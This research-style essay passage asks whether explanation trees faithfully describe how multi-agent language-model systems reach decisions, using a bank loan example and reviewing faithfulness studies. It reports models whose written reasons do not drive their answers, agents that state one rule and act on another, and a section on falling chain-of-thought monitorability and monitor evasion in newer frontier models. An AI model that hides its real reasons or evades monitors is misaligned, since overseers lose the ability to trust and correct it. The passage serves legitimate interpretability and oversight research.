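    | change in the output that the tree predicts
      - change in the output that the system shows |  <=  tolerance
```

A tree is therefore faithful only for certain changes and to a certain accuracy. The definition also requires interventions that leave the model in states it has learned to handle, because how it responds to a corrupted file is poor evidence of how it responds to normal ones.

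### A convincing tree that names the wrong cause

Suppose B writes that a signature is missing and votes to refuse. For applicants whose income B accepts, the bank draws this tree of B's vote:

```
Is every page signed?
|-- no  --> refuse
|-- yes --> approve
```

In fact, B reacts to spelling mistakes in the applicant's letter and then writes down a different objection. In the bank's past files, every applicant with an unsigned page also misspelt several words, and nobody else did.

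| Property | What it requires | This tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of record | The steps match what the agent wrote | B did write that a signature was missing |
| Fidelity | The tree gives the same outputs | It matches B's vote on every past file |
| Plausibility | Readers find it convincing | A missing signature is a good reason to refuse |
| Faithfulness | The tree names the cause | Signing the page does not change B's vote |

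If the applicant signs the page but doesn't change her letter, B still refuses and gives another reason. B approves if she corrects the spelling in her letter, even if she leaves the page unsigned. A tree that splits on spelling would be faithful, though a lending officer might not believe it.

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. How well users perform with an explanation is also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, an explanation could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and do better at their task without learning anything about how the model reached those answers.

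Low fidelity counts against a tree, but high fidelity supports it only if two systems with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that much of the literature assumes this. The assumption is false even for the bank's own policy tree, which refuses the same applicants whichever question comes first. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) likewise notes that two scientific models can behave alike even when only one matches the structure of what they model.

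*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that its steps match the model's internal ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) instead defines behavioural faithfulness as what an observer can assess from written traces alone, while assessing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions.

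*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people better predict the model's answers to similar questions. This definition is attractive because anyone who can run the model can check it, and because prediction is much of what an applicant wants. But the result depends on which similar cases the tester picks. The signature tree predicts B's votes perfectly on files where unsigned pages and misspelt letters occur together, but fails on files where one occurs without the other. If the tester varies one thing at a time, this definition comes close to the one above.

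### The links between the agents and the tree

A tree for a multi-agent decision depends on three links, and each can fail while the others hold:

```
trace link:  an agent's internal computation  ->  its written trace
rule link:   traces and answers  ->  decision rule  ->  output
tree link:   all of the above  ->  the tree
```

Each link has a test in the form of an intervention. The notation do(V = v) means that someone sets V to v from outside and lets everything that depends on V run as usual. This differs from picking out the cases where V happened to be v. Suppose half of the past files are unsigned and misspelt:

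```
P(B approves | page signed)      = 1
P(B approves | do(page signed))  = 0.5
```

B approved every applicant who signed all her pages, because she had also spelt her letter correctly. If the bank adds the missing signatures itself, half of the letters still contain mistakes, and B still refuses those applicants.

### Replaying the decision rule

The rule link is the easiest to test. In the original loan case, A voted to approve and B and C to refuse. To find out whether B's vote mattered, the bank changes it, keeps the other two, and applies the rule again:

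```
output given do(a_B = approve)  =  g(approve, approve, refuse)
                                =  approve
```

This needs no language model. The bank can check that the logged votes reproduce the actual output, then run all eight possible combinations of the three votes. A rule that scores answers over several rounds can be rerun just as exactly if the log contains every round and any random draw that broke a tie.

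When the system uses a judge, the rule is itself a language model. The bank can still replace B's message with an altered message m' and rerun the judge, but it must do this many times to estimate P(refuse | do(m_B = m')). The same applies when a model decides whether two free-text answers match.

Replaying also keeps the final answers of A and C fixed, so it doesn't show what would have happened if B had argued differently in the first round. A and C might then have changed their answers.

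### Why text can't settle what an agent computed

An agent that reacts to the signature and one that reacts to spelling can write the same sentence about the signature, so the sentence can't show which of them wrote it. Foutter and colleagues prove a version of this for driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. Under their definition, a mechanistically faithful trace must be consistent at every step, from the camera image to the manoeuvre. But a model can also write a consistent trace and compute the manoeuvre by a path that bypasses it. An inconsistent trace is therefore unfaithful, but a consistent one may be unfaithful too. Their stricter condition is that a change to a written step must carry through to what the car does. If someone changes the planned action from keeping the lane to turning right, the car must turn right, and the image must have no other path by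 which to restore the old action.

For B, there are two things to test:

```
Is the stated reason a cause of the vote?
    P(B refuses | do(page unsigned)) - P(B refuses | do(page signed))

Does the written reason affect the vote?
    P(B refuses | x, do(trace = "a page is unsigned"))
    - P(B refuses | x, do(trace = "every page is signed"))
```

The bank tests the stated reason by changing the file and letting B write a new trace. It tests the written reason by keeping the file x fixed, editing the trace, and letting B continue to a vote.

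The tests on the file and on the trace can give different results. B may decide to refuse because of the signature before it writes anything. Its trace is then accurate, but editing it doesn't change the vote. Or editing the trace may change the vote even though spelling, which the trace never mentions, also pushed B towards refusing. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that written reasoning can affect a model's behaviour without explaining its internals. A tree that gives the signature as B's reason has to pass the test on the file. If it also presents B's sentences as the steps that led to the vote, it has to pass the test on the trace too.

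Editing a trace is more informative when the correct result of the edit is known. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, use tasks in which a fixed function C turns written fields into a decision. For the loan, the fields m would be B's answers on income and documents, and C would be the bank's policy. The tester changes the fields to m*, keeps the application fixed, and asks for the vote again:

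```
self-consistent:     vote = C(m)
strongly faithful:   vote = C(m)  and  vote after the edit = C(m*)
```

An agent that decides from the application and then fills in matching fields is self-consistent but fails after the edit.

These tests find causes in the file and in the text, but they don't show which computation inside B's model connects the two. To find that, a researcher needs access to the numbers inside the network. Even then, an internal signal can be misleading. Chlenski and colleagues found that five open models distributed their attention over the sentences of a prompt in nearly the same way (median r^2 of 0.904), yet one model's attention barely predicted which sentences changed another model's answer (0.005).

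### Testing the whole tree

The tree link needs an end-to-end test. For every change v that the tree covers, the bank makes the change, reruns the agents, the discussion and the rule, and compares the output with the branch in the tree:

```
T(do(v))   against   P(y | do(v))
```

The nodes in the middle of the tree need a different test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes interchange interventions, in which a researcher copies a variable's value from one run into another. The bank could copy B's answer about the documents from a run on a fully signed file into the run on the unsigned file, then check whether the system makes the decision that the tree's "yes" branch leads to.

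Showing that each step on a path depends on the one before doesn't show that the last step depends on the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

The same can happen with a loan. Agent A notices an unsigned page, looks in the archive and finds a signed copy, so the system approves. A tree could present this as one path from the unsigned page to the approval. Each step would pass its own test, since the unsigned page led A to search and the approval depended on the search. But the chain as a whole fails, because the applicant would also have got the loan, without any search, if she had signed the page. Mueller cites conditions that rule this out, including that every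 route from the first event to the last passes through the middle one.

### When no single vote was necessary

A simple counterfactual test can miss the causes of a majority decision. If all three agents refuse, changing any one vote still leaves a 2 to 1 majority for refusal. By that test, no vote made a difference, and so no agent's reason did either, even though the votes alone produced the refusal.

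Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve the problem by allowing other things to change first. A vote is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some contingency, such as other voters changing sides. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the vote's degree of responsibility is:

```
responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Responsibility is 0 for anything that is not a cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5, before one more voter could overturn it, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, any one of the winning voters could overturn the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1.

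| Result | Votes needed to win | Other votes that must change (k) | Responsibility of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2–1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the closer one, so they are not shares of the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that the degree does not behave like a probability. The degree also ignores intentions, so it doesn't measure moral responsibility.

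The responsibility of a reason can differ from that of a vote. If all three agents refused because of the same missing signature, signing the page would change all three votes, so the signature has a responsibility of 1, although each vote has a responsibility of 1/2. If one agent refused because of the signature, another because of the income and the third because of the length of the loan, correcting one of these would still leave a 2 to 1 vote to refuse, and each reason would have a responsibility of 1/2. A tree of a unanimous decision should therefore show whether its branches rest on the same fact, because a reader who sees only three votes to refuse can't tell whether a signature would have changed the decision.

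### When another reason was waiting

Chockler and Halpern also discuss an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

An agent can have a backup reason in the same way. Suppose B refuses because of the signature, but would otherwise have refused because of a gap in the applicant's employment. Signing the page changes nothing. The signature makes a difference only if the bank also removes the gap:

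```
P(B refuses | do(page signed))                = 1
P(B refuses | do(page signed,   no gap))      = 0
P(B refuses | do(page unsigned, no gap))      = 1
```

The employment gap passes the same kind of test, since it makes a difference once the page is signed. Changes to the file alone can't show which of the two B acted on. In the bottle example, the model needs extra variables that record whose rock hits. Without them, Billy's throw also counts as a cause and Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. Adding them raises her responsibility to 1, but only if we can consider the odd case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses. If that case is ruled out, her responsibility is still 1/2.

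For the loan, the extra variable would be a record of what B checked. If a program asks B about the documents first and stops at the first "no", the log shows that B never reached the question about employment. A free-text trace doesn't establish which checks B made. The applicant needs to hear about both the missing signature and her employment, because the missing signature led to the refusal but signing the page would not have got her the loan.

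A model can also write a reason again after someone deletes it from the trace. Macar and colleagues delete a sentence, have the model continue from that point, and repeat the procedure wherever the content reappears. They define the content's resilience as the number of interventions needed before it stops reappearing. They then compare the outcomes of traces with and without the content, because a single deletion understates the effect of a reason that the model writes again. They also prefer replacements generated by the model, because it may ignore or correct a handwritten sentence that does not fit.

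### A tree that is right by luck

Suppose the bank gives a language model its lending policy and the word "refused", but no messages and no access to the agents. The model produces a tree that attributes the refusal to a missing signature, which happens to be what B reacted to.

This tree is faithful about the signature by the definition above, because it correctly predicts the effect of signing the page. But we cannot use the method that produced it to find out why B refused, because the method would have produced the same tree if B had reacted to spelling.

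*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a test of faithfulness. If an explanation method gives the same output after someone randomises the model's weights, it explains nothing about that model. The bank can run a similar test without access to the weights by replacing B with an agent whose vote has been shown to depend on something else, producing the tree again, and checking whether it changes. One correct tree can't show that a method works, so the bank needs to run this check on many cases before it relies on trees that nobody has tested individually.

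### How much detail a tree may claim

A single refusal can be described correctly at several levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. The goal might be to refuse applicants with unsound documents. The algorithm would include the order of the agent's checks and what it stores between them. The implementation is a long series of matrix multiplications. Explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm, so a tree can describe the goal correctly and still be unfaithful because it gets the order of the checks wrong.

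One view is that a coarse tree is good enough if it is causally correct. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, develop a theory in which a simple causal model can stand for a detailed one, even if the match is only approximate. The basic requirement is that these two procedures give the same result, within a tolerance:

```
change the file, run the whole system, then summarise the result

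summarise the file, make the matching change in the tree,
then follow the tree
```

The bank can establish that signing the page changes the decision without knowing any of the numbers inside B's model. A full account of those numbers would not explain the decision to the applicant. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) observes that the problem is often that the only available causal model is too complicated for people to understand. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that the required precision depends on the use, and that some safety decisions may call for a perfect match while others do not.

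The main objection is that almost anything can pass such a test if the tester can freely choose how the simple model maps to the detailed one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted. If the bank can define "B finds the documents unsound" as whatever pattern of activity precedes a refusal, its tree will always seem right.

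The objection is strong against claims about what happens inside a model, but weaker against trees whose nodes are votes, fixed fields or facts in the file. The meaning of those nodes is set before the test begins, so the bank can't adjust it to fit the result.

Even when a coarse node's meaning is clear, it can also make the tree's predictions wrong. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that abstraction can make a valid causal model invalid, or an invalid one valid. Suppose the node "the documents are unsound" covers both unsigned pages and outdated payslips, but only unsigned pages affect B's vote. Removing a signature then changes the vote, but swapping in an old payslip doesn't. The tree needs a separate node for each problem to predict both results.

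A tree can also be correct but too coarse to be useful. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that calling part of a model "a mathematical function" is valid but uninformative. They propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. For a loan decision, the bank should first choose which changes the tree has to get right, such as a new payslip or an added signature, and then use the smallest tree that predicts their effects.

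The bank can then limit its claims to what it has tested. It might tell the applicant that two of the three agents voted against her, that B approved in 18 of 20 reruns with the page signed, and that nobody has examined how B's model gets from a missing signature to a refusal.

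## What tests of faithfulness have found

Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether a model's written reasons drive its answer, nearly always with one model at a time. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) describes two studies from that year. Turpin and colleagues found that models followed misleading cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed.

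Somov and colleagues ran the published test that comes closest to testing a model-written tree. In their test, a fixed rule derives each decision from a structure.

### Editing a model's own checklist

They gave four tasks to 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. In each task, the model first writes a structure and then an answer:

| Task | Structure | How the answer follows | Cases |
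|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | 6 to 8 items marked true or false | Count the true items | 1,233 |
| Check a claim | Yes or no to between 1 and 7 questions | Combine the answers into a verdict | 178 |
| Check a statement about a table | A query on the table | Run the query | 1,252 |
| Predict a program's output | The value of each variable, line by line | Finish the calculation | 788 |

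The researchers either add an error to a correct structure, so that it leads to a different answer, or replace a wrong structure with the correct one. They then put the edited structure into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and the model adds only the final answer. The original input stays in the prompt, so the model can still ignore the structure and answer from the input.

In one example, a student explains why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen3-8B marks seven of the eight checklist items as true and gives a grade of 7. When the researchers change one of these items to false, the model gives a 6, as it should. For another student, the model marks four items as true but gives a 6. When given the corrected checklist, which has two true items, it gives a 2. Somov and colleagues write that the uncorrected checklist supports the 6, but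 under the task's rule, four true items should give a 4.

These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Structure | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both | Both, as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% | 72% |
| Questions about a claim | 70% | 55% | 46% | 65% |
| Table query | 29% | 48% | 22% | 75% |
| Program variables | 46% | 30% | 23% | 49% |

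The last column matters most for a reader who sees a checklist and an answer that agree. The answer failed to follow the edit in a quarter to a half of these cases, depending on the task.

A model can fail because it can't carry out the rule, or because it takes a shortcut from the input to the answer. Results on the program task suggest a shortcut. As the Qwen models grew from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, the share of answers that fitted their own structure rose from 26% to 74%, but the share that fitted the edited structure fell from 26% to 17%. The larger models were probably good enough at reading code to work out the output directly. Llama 3.1 70B relied on the structure more, and its answers fitted the structure 60% of the time before the edit and 47% after it.

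Grading is harder to do without the checklist, because the grade is a count of its items. The larger models did well on this task, and Qwen3-32B's answers were consistent with the edited checklist 86% of the time. A loan decision may be more like the program task, because an agent with the whole application in its prompt can decide without using the answers it has just written about income and documents.

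Some failures have more to do with the set-up than with reasoning. Under the most forceful version of the prompt, the largest model checked claims with an accuracy of 0%. Poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce that score when there are only two possible verdicts. Somov and colleagues extracted the answers by simple pattern matching, so most of this model's replies probably had the wrong format. Its low scores on claims under the ordinary prompt are doubtful for the same reason. The instructions for checking claims also leave out how the yes-or-no answers combine into a verdict, although the worked examples in the prompt may show it.

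Most models followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. This would be a problem for a loan officer who wants to correct an agent's vote by correcting its checklist. However, the corrections involved only cases that the model had got wrong, which were presumably harder, so the difference may not be due to the direction of the edit.

### Making the structure count

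Somov and colleagues tried to close the gap with a tool, with stronger instructions and with further training. With the tool, the model passes its structure to a program, which calculates the answer. For most of the eight models tested, this left a gap of less than 3 percentage points between the first and third columns of the table above. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on grading because they often copied the checklist wrongly. The size of the improvement is unclear because the gaps reported for the comparison without the tool don't match the main results. For Qwen3-8B on claims, the two figures are 63 and 41 points.

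The improvement is expected, because once a program calculates the answer, a model can only fail by passing on the wrong structure. This is the advantage of an executed tree, but it doesn't show that the model would have relied on the structure without the program.

Using the tool also lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on claims and from 40% to 30% on programs, though accuracy on grading barely changed. Failed calls to the tool may explain part of the drop. The rest probably comes from cases where the model had reached the right answer despite an error in its structure, since the tool turns such an error into a wrong answer. A bank that makes its agents' checklists binding should expect some loss of accuracy too.

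The stronger instructions told the model that someone might have altered the structure, and that the structure takes priority over the original input. Somov and colleagues conclude that this helps only a little, which is true of the two 8B models they focus on. With the most forceful wording, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that passed both tests rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on claims. Larger models improved on claims, Qwen3-32B from 50% to 76% and Llama 3.1 70B from 59% to 75%. On programs, the instructions made almost no difference to any of these models.

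The researchers did the further training with direct preference optimisation, the method that also trains AgentAuditor's auditor. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the rejected one kept the old answer. This raised Qwen3-8B from 52% to 73% on grading and from 30% to 37% on programs. On claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share that passed both tests fell from 31% to 29%. Training can evidently make a model more accurate without making its answers depend more on what it writes.

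None of the models is nearly as capable as the best models of 2026, and the Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. The method also needs a fixed rule, because if a bank asks its agents to weigh income against documents as they see fit, nobody can say which vote should follow from an edited checklist.

### Recovering a hidden decision tree

Somov and colleagues did not know how their models reached their answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the decision rules themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions, each according to its own random decision tree. Every input has ten named fields, of which each tree uses between one and four. In one scenario, the fields include a risk estimate, the level of oversight and whether logging is on.

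A third of the models also learned to state the true reason after each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason that mentions only fields the tree doesn't use, and the rest received no training in explaining their decisions.

GPT-5.1 then acted as the investigator. It received ten inputs with the model's decisions and wrote down the rule the model seemed to be using. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the model's explanations or a readout of its internal workings. The table shows how often the predictions matched the model's decisions. Guessing would be right about half the time.

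| Extra information | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

A gradient measures how much the output would shift if part of the input changed slightly, so it resembles a very small intervention. Relevance patching refines this idea. Circuit tracing maps the internal features that lead to an output, but the maps did not help the investigator.

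Zhong and colleagues examined why only some readouts helped. With relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the tree accounted for 55.5% of the variation in the fields' scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, the figure was 2.3%, while the field's name accounted for 46.8%. The logit lens showed which fields the model had read, but hardly anything about which ones mattered to the decision.

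True explanations improved the predictions by 8.8 points and false ones lowered them by 1.9. The harm may have been small because the investigator could check each explanation against ten real decisions, which an applicant who sees only one decision and one reason cannot do.

Even the true explanations left many decisions unpredicted. Each explanation describes a single path, and a tree with four levels has 16 paths, so ten cases can't cover them all. The explanations also stopped after ten tokens, which is probably too short for a path with three or four conditions.

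Deeper trees were hard to recover by any method. For models without explanations, relevance patching gave 96.6% accuracy when the tree had one question and 60.8% when it had four, compared with 94.4% and 57.2% for the ten decisions alone. Relevance patching helped more with identifying the right fields, raising the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7% for trees with four questions. An investigator can know which fields matter and still mispredict decisions because it doesn't know the thresholds or how the questions fit together.

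A much simpler method did nearly as well as looking inside the model. An ordinary program, with no access to explanations or internals, took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten cases and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. This method used the fact that the hidden rule was a tree. The bank doesn't know that about its agents, which may not decide by anything like a tree.

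The models wrote their explanations after deciding, so even a true explanation played no part in causing the decision. The investigator also had only ten random inputs, whereas a bank can write its own test applications.

### Poker players that break their own rule

Wang's agents play Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. In the most informative runs, each agent writes down its estimated chance of winning (its equity) and the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it. It then copies out this rule and states a decision:

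```
fold    if equity < pot odds
raise   if equity > pot odds + 0.05
call    otherwise
```

This makes it possible to check separately whether the decision follows from the agent's own numbers and rule, and whether the agent then does what it has decided. Agents almost always did what they had decided. When they stated their decision in a fixed format, the action differed from it in 0.7% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

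When Wang instead searched Haiku's free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate of mismatches was 26.4%. The search often picked up an option the agent had considered and rejected. A program that builds a tree from agents' messages could make the same mistake, so the agents should put their votes in a separate field.

The first step failed more often. One agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and copied out the rule, which says to raise, but then called, citing its hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke the rule this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), and DeepSeek did so in 3%. These figures are probably too low, because Wang looked for such cases only among decisions that also differed from a reference action calculated by simulation.

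In a separate run with Haiku, Wang told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically and not to add remarks about the quality of the hand. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. The agents could therefore apply the rule in many cases where they would otherwise have set it aside.

All but one of the 218 departures were more cautious than the rule, which Wang attributes to hedging. The pattern comes partly from the rule itself, because it requires a raise very often, and any other action is then more cautious. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any equity above 5%. Raising with so little equity is poor strategy, and an agent that departs from the rule may be acting on a better one than the one it copied out.

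The remark about marginal strength may then be the agent's real reason. A tree with only the numbers and the rule would wrongly lead to "raise", but adding the remark might make it faithful. Agent C could do the same with a loan if it wrote that the income must be three times the repayment, calculated that the applicant's is 3.4 times, and still refused because her earnings are irregular.

### Explanations in a game between agents

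*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses poker. Six language models play against each other and against five programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, an agent writes a short rationale and fills in a structured record of its reasons. Several language models, in turn, then audit the explanation, as does a program that checks for contradictions and missing claims. These auditors label an explanation "rationalised" if, for example, it contradicts the state of the game or leaves out beliefs that matter to the action.

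| Shared cards on the table | Decisions | Rationalised, language model | Rationalised, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Both auditors flagged more explanations as rationalised once there were shared cards to consider. The share flagged by the language model doubled at that point and then stayed almost level. The share flagged by the program rose more steadily. About a third of that rise occurred because the program flagged every action that counted as high-risk, and the share of these actions grew from 9% to 17%.

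It is hard to tell how much of the remaining rise is due to worse explanations. Wang and colleagues found that the language model auditors became less reliable in later stages, where they also reported the most rationalisation. Neither auditor reruns the agent with something changed, so the label measures how well an explanation fits the situation, not whether it is faithful.

In another part of the study, the researchers intervened on the numerical profile that each agent keeps of every opponent, which scores traits such as aggressiveness from 0 to 1. They changed one trait, for instance from 0.5 to 0.92, kept everything else the same, and repeated the decision 50 times for each model and direction. Changing aggressiveness altered the agent's action in 26% of cases, and changing tolerance of risk altered it in 27%. The new actions were in the expected direction 89% and 88% of the time, respectively.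 An agent's profile of another agent can therefore influence what it does. But the players are opponents who never reach a joint decision, and the researchers did not check whether the agents' explanations predicted the changes in action.

### Frontier models that are harder to monitor

Faithfulness may also change from one generation of models to the next. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a position paper on using models' written reasoning to spot misbehaviour. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they considered the method valuable but warned that it might not last.

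OpenAI now uses the term monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety overview reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, puts Astra's monitorability significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

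In the same safety overview, OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors in some tests, according to the system card thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A model with low monitorability can still be faithful about some of its reasons. It could leave out an intention to cheat in one task and correctly name a missing signature as its reason in another. But a reasoning tree can only include what the agents write, so it will be less complete if newer models write less about what matters to their decisions. A bank that replaces its agents' model should repeat any tests it relies on, because the old model's results may not hold for the new one.

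### What is known about each link

These experiments mostly test whether an agent's trace reflects its computation, and they show that it can fail to do so even when the trace and the answer agree. Two further studies extend the method to agents that act. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and has the agent continue from there, so the later steps can change too. It then compares the new answer, which it calls counterfactual, with the original. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) swaps words such as "left" and "right" in the reasoning of a model that navigates. In its example, the swap changes the decision stated at the end of the reasoning, so the test is mainly of whether the model acts on its stated decision. Wang's poker agents almost never failed to do this.

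The link between the agents' answers and the output needs an experiment only when a judge decides the output. The grading task of Somov and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect, because counting the true items on a checklist is much like counting votes. On average, the models' grades matched their own checklists only 63% of the time, though the best model, Qwen3-4B, reached 92%. If a bank wants its judge to follow the majority, it should have a program count the votes.

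The link between the whole process and the tree has the least evidence. *Pando* tests whether an investigator can recover a known tree, but only from single models. *DCFA* (2026) uses checks modelled on counterfactuals in multi-agent systems, but to find the source of failures rather than to test explanations. Jin and colleagues come closest. They remove arguments from a graph of a discussion and recalculate the winner, but they do not rerun the agents.

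No published study appears to have built a decision tree for a multi-agent decision, changed the facts in its nodes, and run the agents again to see whether their output changes as the tree predicts. The success rates for the separate links can't replace this test, because they come from different tasks and models, and an error in one link may make an error in the next more likely.

The test would take little computing for a small tree. The loan tree asks about income and documents, so the bank needs four versions of the application. If the bank runs each version 20 times, and each of three agents writes two messages per run, the agents would write 480 messages in total. Twenty runs per version are enough to detect a change from almost certain refusal to almost certain approval, but too few to detect small effects, because an approval rate near one half would have a standard error of about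 11 percentage points.
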